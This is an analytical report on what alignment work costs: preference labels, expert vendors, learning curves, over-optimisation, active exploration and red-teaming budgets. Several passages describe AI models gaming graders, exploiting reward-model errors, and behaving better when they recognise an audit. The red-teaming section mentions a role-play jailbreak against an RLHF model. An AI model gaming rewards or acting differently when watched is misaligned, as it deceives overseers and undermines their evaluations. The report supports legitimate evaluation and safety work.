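*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) uses a much lower price of $1.30 to $1.55 per label. It divides the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project paid crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples the project produced. This covers only the workers' pay. A vendor also has to cover recruitment, management and profit, which take about a third of revenue at the vendor Mercor, so a dollar of pay becomes roughly $1.50 on the invoice. With that markup and three people judging each pair, $1.30 becomes about $5.85, close to the bottom of Lambert's range. The two prices are therefore compatible,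 and the choice between them depends on how many people check each label. The paper estimates that a model's label costs a cent or two.

### From general raters to paid experts

Meta bought its labels for Llama 2 when most labels were judgements of ordinary chat. As models took on harder work, buyers needed people who could tell whether a proof or a program was right. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's next dataset, which used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They were not allowed to use language models. Just over half of the 40,476 comparisons covered science, code or languages other than English.

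Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruiting platform, has become one of the largest suppliers of such people. In February 2026 its experts could earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), citing Business Insider, gives a top rate of $100 an hour, more than 30,000 contractors and total pay of over $1.5 million a day. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, or half an hour's pay at the top rate. Many contractors must work only occasionally or earn much less than the top rate, so multiplying full-time hours by $100 will overestimate the cost of much of the work.

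The work has also changed. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), and grade responses against it. Writing a rubric takes longer than choosing between two answers, but a program or a model can apply it to any number of responses. Rubrics work less well where people's tastes differ. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to make a model funnier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, concluded that the company would need experts in what people find funny in different places.

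Vendors now also sell complete reinforcement learning tasks, each with a prompt, a setting to work in and a grader. In Epoch AI's interviews with 18 people in the industry, Barber and Denain found typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and rare cases of $20,000. If a vendor passes on two thirds of the price to an expert earning $100 an hour, $200 buys a little over an hour of work and $2,000 buys about 13 hours. The simulated software the model works in can cost extra, around $20,000 for a copy of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as letting the vendor sell the same material to others.

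Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train the open model Qwen3.5, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the prices that Barber and Denain found, the 1,928 training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million.

Tasks also go out of date, but for a different reason from preference labels. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at one task, so the model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. Buyers want the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at the start, and may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A more capable model therefore needs harder tasks, which generally take an expert longer to write.

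Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main constraint on growth. One founder said that finding experts wasn't very hard but managing them was. Supervisors have to check that contractors aren't passing off a language model's work as their own. Graders also need many rounds of testing, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. Good supervision therefore comes closer than expert hours to meeting the supply test for a bottleneck, since a vendor has to train supervisors before it can use a larger budget well. (Tasks that even experts struggle to judge are a separate problem.)

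These constraints have not stopped vendors from growing. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays The Information's report on a company financial document, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and the company expected to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and argued that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. Foody sells that knowledge, so he has an interest in the claim, but his customers' spending so far supports it.

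### Whether labels cost more than compute

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They divided the combined estimated revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox by the compute cost of the final training runs of that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

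The two halves of this ratio cover different things. Vendor revenue includes everything the vendors sold, such as data that teaches coding and other skills, even to customers whose models are not on the list. The compute half counts only final runs. Zhu and Kang's footnotes say that it excludes earlier research and the cost of building the computing infrastructure. Research can use far more compute than final runs, as it did in Olmo 3's post-training. If developers' total compute spending in 2024 was more than 3.1 times their spending on final runs, they spent more on compute than on labelling.

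Barber and Denain reach the opposite conclusion by counting research compute. They cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Even if OpenAI had been Mercor's only customer, June's rate of $2 billion a year would have been about a tenth of that. The $1 billion that Anthropic, a smaller company, reportedly discussed spending on environments also looks small beside such budgets. Barber and Denain conclude that spending on compute will still far exceed spending on environments. Their comparison leaves out preference labels and other human data, but spending on these would have to be very large to close the gap.

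Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that most of the growth in labelling costs comes from Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect the pace to last. The 88-fold figure is implausible as growth in the vendors' total sales. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and if total sales had risen 88-fold to about that amount, all the vendors together would have earned only about $10 million in 2023. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which one very small company can outweigh the rest. It is therefore poor evidence for their warning that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress.

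Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per sample. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in training compute and used about 140,000 samples. At the assumed price, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. The two costs would be equal at about $3.60 per sample. Many of the samples may not have needed human labelling, and Zhu and Kang note that their price applies only if people did the work. SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 annotations, which they value at $60,000. The annotations would cost more than the compute at any price above 60 cents each, so the conclusion that data costs more is much safer for this model.

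These cases support the narrower claim that a team can easily spend more on people than on chips if it follows a proven recipe, does little research of its own and buys human-written data. A large developer also has to pay for the research that produced the recipe.

### Working out a label bill

An estimate for one generation of models needs four numbers:

label cost = usable labels per round × price per label ÷ (1 − share discarded) × rounds per generation

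The estimate divides by one minus the discarded share because the developer has to buy extra labels to replace the ones it throws out. A developer that discards 30% of its labels has to buy 100,000 to keep 70,000. A round is one purchase of new labels for an updated model. Llama 2 went through five successive versions, which suggests five rounds as a starting point.

The table estimates the cost of three purchases, using assumed item counts and discard rates. The $10 for a general rater falls within Lambert's range. The $40 for an expert covers 15 minutes of work at $100 an hour, plus the vendor's one-third share. The $1,000 for a task is near the middle of the range that Barber and Denain found.

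| | General raters | Experts comparing responses | Graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable items per round | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Price per item | $10 | $40 | $1,000 |
| Share discarded | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Items bought per round | 142,857 | 28,571 | 6,250 |
| Cost per round | $1.4 million | $1.1 million | $6.3 million |
| Rounds per generation | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost per generation | $7.1 million | $5.7 million | $6.3 million |

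Each input can change the estimate substantially. With general raters, Lambert's price range alone gives anything from $3.6 million to $14 million. Discarding half the labels instead of 30% raises the $7.1 million estimate to $10 million, while cutting five rounds to two lowers it to $2.9 million. A total like Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons already includes every round, so it only needs to be multiplied by the price. Any labels that Meta discarded before counting would need to be added separately.

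The formula leaves out the cost of the developer's own staff. In his 2023 post on Llama 2, Lambert thought this kind of preference training needed a team of at least six to ten people. Eight people at an assumed $250,000 a year would cost $500,000 over three months, as much as the small contract described above. Only part of the result counts as an alignment cost, and that part is small for the graded tasks in the third column.

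Pretraining the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute example would cost about $10 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At the 0.5% share measured for Olmo 3's chat version, its chat-style reinforcement learning would cost $50,000 to $110,000. The $7.1 million for labels from general raters is more than 60 times that, and between a third and three quarters of the pretraining cost. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a level most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, pretraining would cost $160 million to $370 million by the same calculation. If the developer needed no more labels than before, they would cost about 2 to 4% as much as pretraining.

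## Measuring how many labels are enough

Lambert's prices for a preference label vary by a factor of four, but the number of labels developers buy varies more, from roughly 100,000 for InstructGPT to 1.4 million for Llama 2. A team can find out how many it needs by training on increasing amounts of data and testing each result.

### Plotting a learning curve

The team trains one model on a small random part of its labels, another on twice as many, and so on up to the full set. Every run starts from the same fine-tuned model, which is also the baseline. Each trained model and the baseline then answer prompts that no run has trained on, and raters choose between the two answers. The win rate is the share of choices that go to the trained model, so 50% means no improvement. Researchers call a plot of win rate against the number of labels a learning curve.

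The number of labels goes on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same width. On a linear axis that runs to 200,000, every run with 25,000 labels or fewer would fall in the first eighth of the plot, where the model usually improves fastest. Equal steps also suit a buyer deciding whether to double the order. The table shows invented results at $10 per label.

| Labels | Win rate | Cost of the added labels | Cost per added point |
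|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 60% | | |
| 25,000 | 64% | $125,000 | $31,000 |
| 50,000 | 67% | $250,000 | $83,000 |
| 100,000 | 69% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 200,000 | 69.5% | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The win rate climbs steadily at first, but the price of each additional point rises about 60-fold down the table. The developer should stop buying labels when spending the same money elsewhere would improve the model more.

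With 1,000 test prompts, a measured win rate of 69% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the last half-point in the table could easily be chance. Detecting a half-point difference reliably would take about 70,000 comparisons per model. Testing five models on 1,000 prompts each takes 5,000 judgements, or $50,000 at the same price, which is cheap if it prevents an unnecessary $1 million order.

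### What a flat curve means

Where the curve is flat, another batch of the same kind of labels will improve the model very little, and the developer can spend the money elsewhere. A different kind of label might still help. The curve can flatten because the reward model is too small to learn more, because the prompts are repetitive, or because the labels describe responses from an old version of the model.

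A learning curve can also be flat at the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models of all sizes did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but improved with more data beyond that. A team that runs a pilot with 1,000 labels could wrongly conclude that more labels don't help.

The best-known report of a plateau is *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The researchers trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters and concluded that RLHF benefits less from extra data and compute than pretraining does. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind later cited the study in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) as evidence that even a large increase in preference data brings little gain.

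When Hou and colleagues used more than 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model, scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then barely moved, although the scores the reward model gave kept rising. This stage used no new labels, so the plateau supports the narrower conclusion that using fewer prompts can save compute.

Hou and colleagues found that their reward model kept improving as they gave it more training data. They used 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, and tested how well the model picked the best of 4 or 64 answers. Performance rose almost in proportion to the number of questions, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same ones. The labels marked answers as right or wrong, so the result may not hold for matters of taste. On a test of general preferences, a reward model with 9 billion parameters gave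 better results than one with 32 billion, and Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had learned the noise in people's judgements. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good prompts for reinforcement learning.

Adding more prompts can lower performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell as the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, and suggests that good training prompts are scarce.

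### Over-optimisation

The drift penalty guards against over-optimisation. Moderate training mostly produces responses that people prefer, but harder training increasingly produces responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, answers may become very long if longer answers happened to be better in the labelled data.

Measuring how many labels are enough would have required a huge number of labels from people, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the large model.

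With best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, true quality followed a simple formula:

R = d(a − b·d)

Here R is the gain in true quality and d is the square root of the drift D in the training objective given earlier. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain as d grows. The slope is zero at d = a/2b, where the gain peaks at a²/4b. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, returns to its starting level at d = 10, and then falls below it. Halving b doubles both the peak gain and the value of d where it occurs. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with b·log d in place of b·d.

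More labels gave a higher peak true score and less over-optimisation. Four passes through the same labels used more computation but gave the same true score as one pass, while a single pass through four times as much data gave a substantially higher one.

Collecting new labels during training also helps. If the team splits the same total drift into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. Going from one round to five adds 1.6 × b·d, and going from five to ten adds 0.7 × b·d. This assumes a and b stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

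Over-optimisation also affects methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the peak moves with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

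gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(D, log(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of those covered are relevant, and at best the labels let the model choose the best of them. If quality follows a bell curve with spread σ, the best of n draws improves very slowly, as the square root of log n. The number of labels also limits the useful drift D, which is how far training moves the model from its starting point. Once D exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the labels can't support further drift, and training harder risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many labels raise that limit by about 2.3.

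They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 labels. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that quality rises slowly with M.

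Under this rule, going from 100,000 labels to a million improves the model about 80% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes 100 times as many new labels. The curve never goes completely flat on a logarithmic axis, but each further gain takes many more labels. Aouad and colleagues also searched for the best amount of optimisation at each number of labels. A team plotting its own curve should do the same, using separate prompts to choose that amount, because a fixed training length can make a larger set of labels look useless.

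### Getting more from each label

All these curves assume that the team chooses which responses to label without knowing what it most needs to learn. Asghari and colleagues tested whether choosing responses better could shift the whole curve. They started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They used 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, plus 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

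The experiment simulated the raters with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The reward model scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the first, and picked the first with that probability. The experiment compared four algorithms with similar numbers of parameters.

| Algorithm | Responses that the rater compares | When the language model changes |
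|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Written by the starting model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Written by the latest version | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start |
| Online RLHF | Written by the current model | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model's most informative pair | Every 64 labels |

In offline RLHF, the reward model's scores become less accurate as training goes on, which is why Meta kept collecting new labels for Llama 2. With continual updates, each new batch of labels covers the language model's current outputs, so the labels can correct reward model errors that the language model has begun to exploit. Retraining more often gives some of the same benefit, but each retraining takes more compute. The online algorithm instead adjusts both models slightly after each batch.

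Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. Without the nudge, the signal was the predicted probability that a response would win, minus a half, so a response with a 60% chance of winning got +0.1 and one with a 40% chance got −0.1. Lowering the learning rate also delayed the collapse, but it produced a worse model.

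Information-directed exploration adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. It attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, which increase its size by well under 5%. The networks start from different random weights and learn from the same labels, so they agree except where the labels leave the answer uncertain. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The rater sees the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most.

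A label is more informative when the networks disagree than when they all predict a close call. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance for each response, people probably have no clear preference, and another label would add little information. If half the networks predict 90% for one response and the other half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but one label will show that many of them are wrong. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

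Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At $10 per label, using 180,000 fewer labels would save about $1.8 million.

### From 200,000 labels to a billion

The study's most striking number is a forecast that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. Asghari and colleagues fitted each algorithm's results with the formula

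win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/n₀)^(−s)

where n is the number of labels, n₀ is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and s sets how fast the curve rises from there. They then extended both curves. The offline curve had to go 5,000 times past its last measurement. The exploration curve had to go at least five times further than its data, since there were only 200,000 training prompts with one label each.

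The forecast depends mainly on the ratio between the two values of s. For exploration's gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, its s must be about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.5, 1 million exploration labels would match about 71 million offline labels. If it were 1, the gain would stay at 10-fold and they would match 10 million. Curves that look alike up to 200,000 labels can differ greatly at a billion, and the formula that Aouad and colleagues fitted to offline training has a different shape.

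The 1,000-fold gain would not be a 1,000-fold saving either, because no developer would spend $10 billion on a billion labels at $10 each. If the forecast is right, exploration would let developers reach a quality they couldn't otherwise afford. The measured tenfold gain is the better figure for estimating savings, with some allowance for its limits.

### How far the measured gain carries over

The rater in the experiment was a program with one consistent set of preferences, while real raters differ from each other, get tired and misread instructions. The same program also judged the comparisons behind the final win rates, so if the trained model had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator, that would have counted as an improvement. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the model being trained so that its preferences would be hard to learn, as human preferences are.

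The program also answered immediately. Updating every 64 labels means more than 300 updates over 20,000 labels, each of which needs new judgements first. Vendors usually deliver labels in weekly batches, so a six-week contract for 20,000 labels would allow about six updates. That schedule is closer to periodic RLHF, and it's unclear how much of the gain would remain.

The experiment covered one model size. Hou and colleagues found that the average gain from RLHF on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the model being trained grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters and the reward model stayed the same. A developer with a much larger model can't assume the same improvement or the same saving in labels.

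A win rate also measures average preference, so it is a poor measure of rare harmful behaviour. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss it. Losing every such comparison would lower the model's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Choosing informative pairs can't help if none of the prompts trigger the behaviour. Developers therefore still have reason to look for failures after a flat learning curve has given them reason to stop buying general preference labels.

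No other group appears to have replicated the tenfold result. The published description leaves out details that a replication would need, and the prompts come from an internal Google collection. Related experiments on smaller models have found smaller gains. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, sent prompts to the rater only when 20 small networks disagreed about the best response, and let the reward model label the rest. On a model with 8 billion parameters, this method used 18,300 labels and scored 44.4% on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, while online DPO used 38,400 labels and scored 40.5%. Online DPO also uses labels on fresh responses, so the twofold saving excludes the part of DeepMind's gain that came from moving away from offline training. The experiment was a single run with a simulated rater, and on a second test, after a correction for style, neither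 method was clearly better than the starting model.

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to which pairs to train on. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling the most uncertain pairs produced slightly better reward models than labelling random pairs, but DPO training on the uncertain pairs produced worse language models. Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality worked much better. The DeepMind algorithm may avoid this problem because it uses uncertainty to choose what the rater sees, but also trains the language model on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest.

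### Trading compute for labels

Information-directed exploration needs many more responses per label than offline RLHF. Offline RLHF generates four per label, two for the rater to compare and two more when it trains the language model. Exploration generates 32, with 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for a second prompt used only for training. At equal quality, the total is about the same, because exploration needs 20,000 labels (640,000 responses) and offline RLHF needs 200,000 (800,000 responses). Exploration would use more compute in total if it reduced the number of labels by less than a factor of eight.

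If exploration needs g times fewer labels, it is cheaper when

g × (L + 4c) > L + 32c

where L is the price of a label and c is the cost of writing one response. This leaves out the compute for scoring and updating. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues used, a 1,000-token chat response costs 1.5 cents, so 32 of them cost 48 cents, far less than a $10 label. Even a twofold saving in labels is then well worth the compute. A 100,000-token agent rollout costs $1.50. With a twofold saving and expert labels at $40, the two sides are $92 and $88, and the advantage nearly disappears. With a tenfold saving, exploration is cheaper at any price.

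Singhal and colleagues measured the tradeoff between compute and labels on a model with about 1 billion parameters. Over three runs, their method used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, while online DPO used about 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. The 93 extra GPU-hours would cost about $190 at $2 each, and the 110,000 labels saved would cost $1.1 million at $10 each. For a model 100 times larger, the extra compute would still cost about $19,000.

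## Budgeting red teaming and the search for rare failures

The cost of red teaming for rare failures that a win rate misses depends on the cost of each attempt and how often attempts succeed.

### Paying people to attack a model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on its own models from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. In each attack, a worker tried to make a model say something harmful in conversation, then rated the attempt from 0 to 4. Anthropic recruited most of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. It paid the 17 workers from Upwork, a freelancing site, $20 an hour. Paying for all the attacks at the Mechanical Turk rates would have cost $58,000 to $74,000, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as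 successful, so each success would have cost roughly $4 to $5.

The quality of the attacks varied. About 50 workers produced 80% of them, and some of these workers reused a template, changing a word or two each time to get through more tasks. Other people reviewed 1,000 of the attacks and often disagreed about which had succeeded. Their agreement score was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

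Ganguli and colleagues also tested how a model's size affects how hard it is to attack. They used models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions: a plain model, one prompted with examples of good behaviour, one that wrote 16 responses and offered only the least harmful, and one trained with RLHF. Measured by a reward model's scores for the conversations, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the others. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. If the reward model's scores are right, a developer that trains larger models with RLHF needs more attempts to find each failure.

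### Turning attacks into training data

At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave every attack two chances to succeed and produced a preference label. Most conversations had one to four turns, so workers earned about 40 cents to $1.90 per label.

Anthropic trained the reward model for its RLHF versions on comparisons from attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, so it directed 17,739 of the attacks at that model. It added separate labels for helpfulness, because a model can avoid all harm by refusing every request.

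Attack data, like other preference labels, goes out of date as models change. Anthropic's staff found that they could get harmful answers from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the crowdworkers' data.

New uses also make the data less relevant. The 2022 models had learned some programming, but none of the workers asked for malicious code. Developers now need to know what a model does over hundreds of steps with real tools, which they can't learn from a four-turn chat. They also need more expert testers, because Anthropic couldn't tell whether its crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge a dangerous answer.

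### How many attempts a rare failure takes

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, a tester has to reduce that chance to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

attempts. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 80% confidence, ln(0.2) is about −1.6, so the tester needs 1.6/p attempts. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts to find with 95% confidence and 1,600 with 80%.

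By the same rule, a tester who finds no failures in n attempts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Measuring how often a failure happens takes more attempts than seeing it once. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that a one-in-100,000 event requires about a million samples. Those would contain about ten failures, giving a standard error of roughly a third of the estimated rate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 failures, or 100/p attempts, where p is the failure rate.

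### The price of an attempt

Much of this testing now uses automated audits. Anthropic (2025) released Petri, an open-source tool for these audits, and tried it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, each a short description of a scenario to test. An auditor model writes the user's messages and simulates any tools, usually for up to 30 turns, and a judge model then scores the conversation. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's documentation, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the tested model to support irrational plans.

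*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports an average of 717,000 tokens per Petri run, 65% of them used by the auditor. The auditor rereads the growing conversation at every turn, but providers such as Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal price for text that a model has recently processed. A developer could save money with a smaller auditor, but Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* describes a weak auditor as the most common cause of disappointing audits.

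In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a basic Petri audit cost between $0.83 and $1.53 depending on the tested model, excluding the judge. A more realistic version cost $19 to $34. At each turn of the realistic audit, the auditor drafts four possible actions and revises each one twice, using advice from a copy of the tested model, which then picks the most realistic. This takes 32 model calls per turn instead of two. The actual cost reached $79 per audit for one model because the software reprocessed the same text at full price, and the $19 to $34 range corrects for that.

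Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed copies of the tested model an audit and a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit over the real conversation 10% of the time when the audit was basic and 26% of the time when it was a more expensive, realistic one. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 2% and 7%, so it could still recognise most of the expensive audits.

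The cost of testing an agent as it operates real software falls between the two prices. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports that a search for unintended behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $7.03 per run, about 94% of which paid for the agent's own work. Each run included about three attempts at the task.

The table applies the 3/p rule to the prices for auditing Opus 4.8, $1.44 and $33.80, and to the 1.5 cents for a 1,000-token chat response from the earlier label calculation. It treats each run of the software agent as a single trial.

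| Kind of trial | Price per trial | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat response | $0.015 | $45 | $45,000 |
| Basic audit | $1.44 | $4,300 | $4.3 million |
| Crowdworker's attack at 2022 pay | $1.70 | $5,100 | $5.1 million |
| Agent using real software | $7.03 | $21,000 | $21 million |
| Realistic audit | $33.80 | $101,000 | $101 million |

The basic audit costs about as much as a crowdworker's attack did in 2022 but is much easier to run in large numbers. Those workers completed at least ten conversations an hour, so three million attacks would take them up to 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

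A team with $10,000 could buy about 6,900 basic audits of Opus 4.8 and would probably find any failure that occurs more than once in 2,300 audits. The same money buys 296 realistic audits, which would probably be enough to find failures that occur more than once in about 100. Realistic audits are therefore the cheaper way to find a failure only if they make it at least 23 times as likely. They could do so for behaviour that the model hides whenever it suspects a test, but probably don't for most current misbehaviour. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on much longer basic audits, the worst parts of those audits contained more worrying behaviour than the realistic audits did.

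The 3/p rule also assumes that trials are independent, and audits often aren't. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test with 1,500 audits of each model, 100 scenarios for each of 15 failure modes. Scores within a failure mode were correlated, so the audits provided less evidence than 1,500 independent ones would have. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,500 audits give about as much information as 138 independent ones.

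### Test size and deployment size

At 100 million uses a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses happens about 100 times a day. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, and at that volume the same failure would happen 2,500 times a day. Yet a test with a million trials would have a 37% chance of missing it.

Small tests can miss failures that would happen many times a day in a widely used model. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, but at 100 million uses a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 failures daily. This estimate assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Red teamers choose scenarios likely to elicit misbehavior, so a failure that appears in one of 1,000 audits may be far rarer among real users.

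### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Sampling many responses to each prompt is one way to learn more from a test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one response to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 responses to each. When a prompt has a low probability of producing a failure, a single response shows almost nothing about that probability.

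*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale than the test. The method, developed mainly at Anthropic, measures the failure probability of each prompt in a small test set and looks at the ten highest. These follow a regular pattern in which the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

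For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³) and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts fails once in 100 (10⁻²). The tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will fail about 5% of the time (10^−1.33), and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. This forecast costs $1,500 if developers sample 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts at 1.5 cents per response. Testing all 100,000 prompts the same way would cost $150,000.

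Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts did so in 72%.

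Forecasts can also help a team decide how to spend its red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues had to choose between many prompts written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports only the 79% figure.

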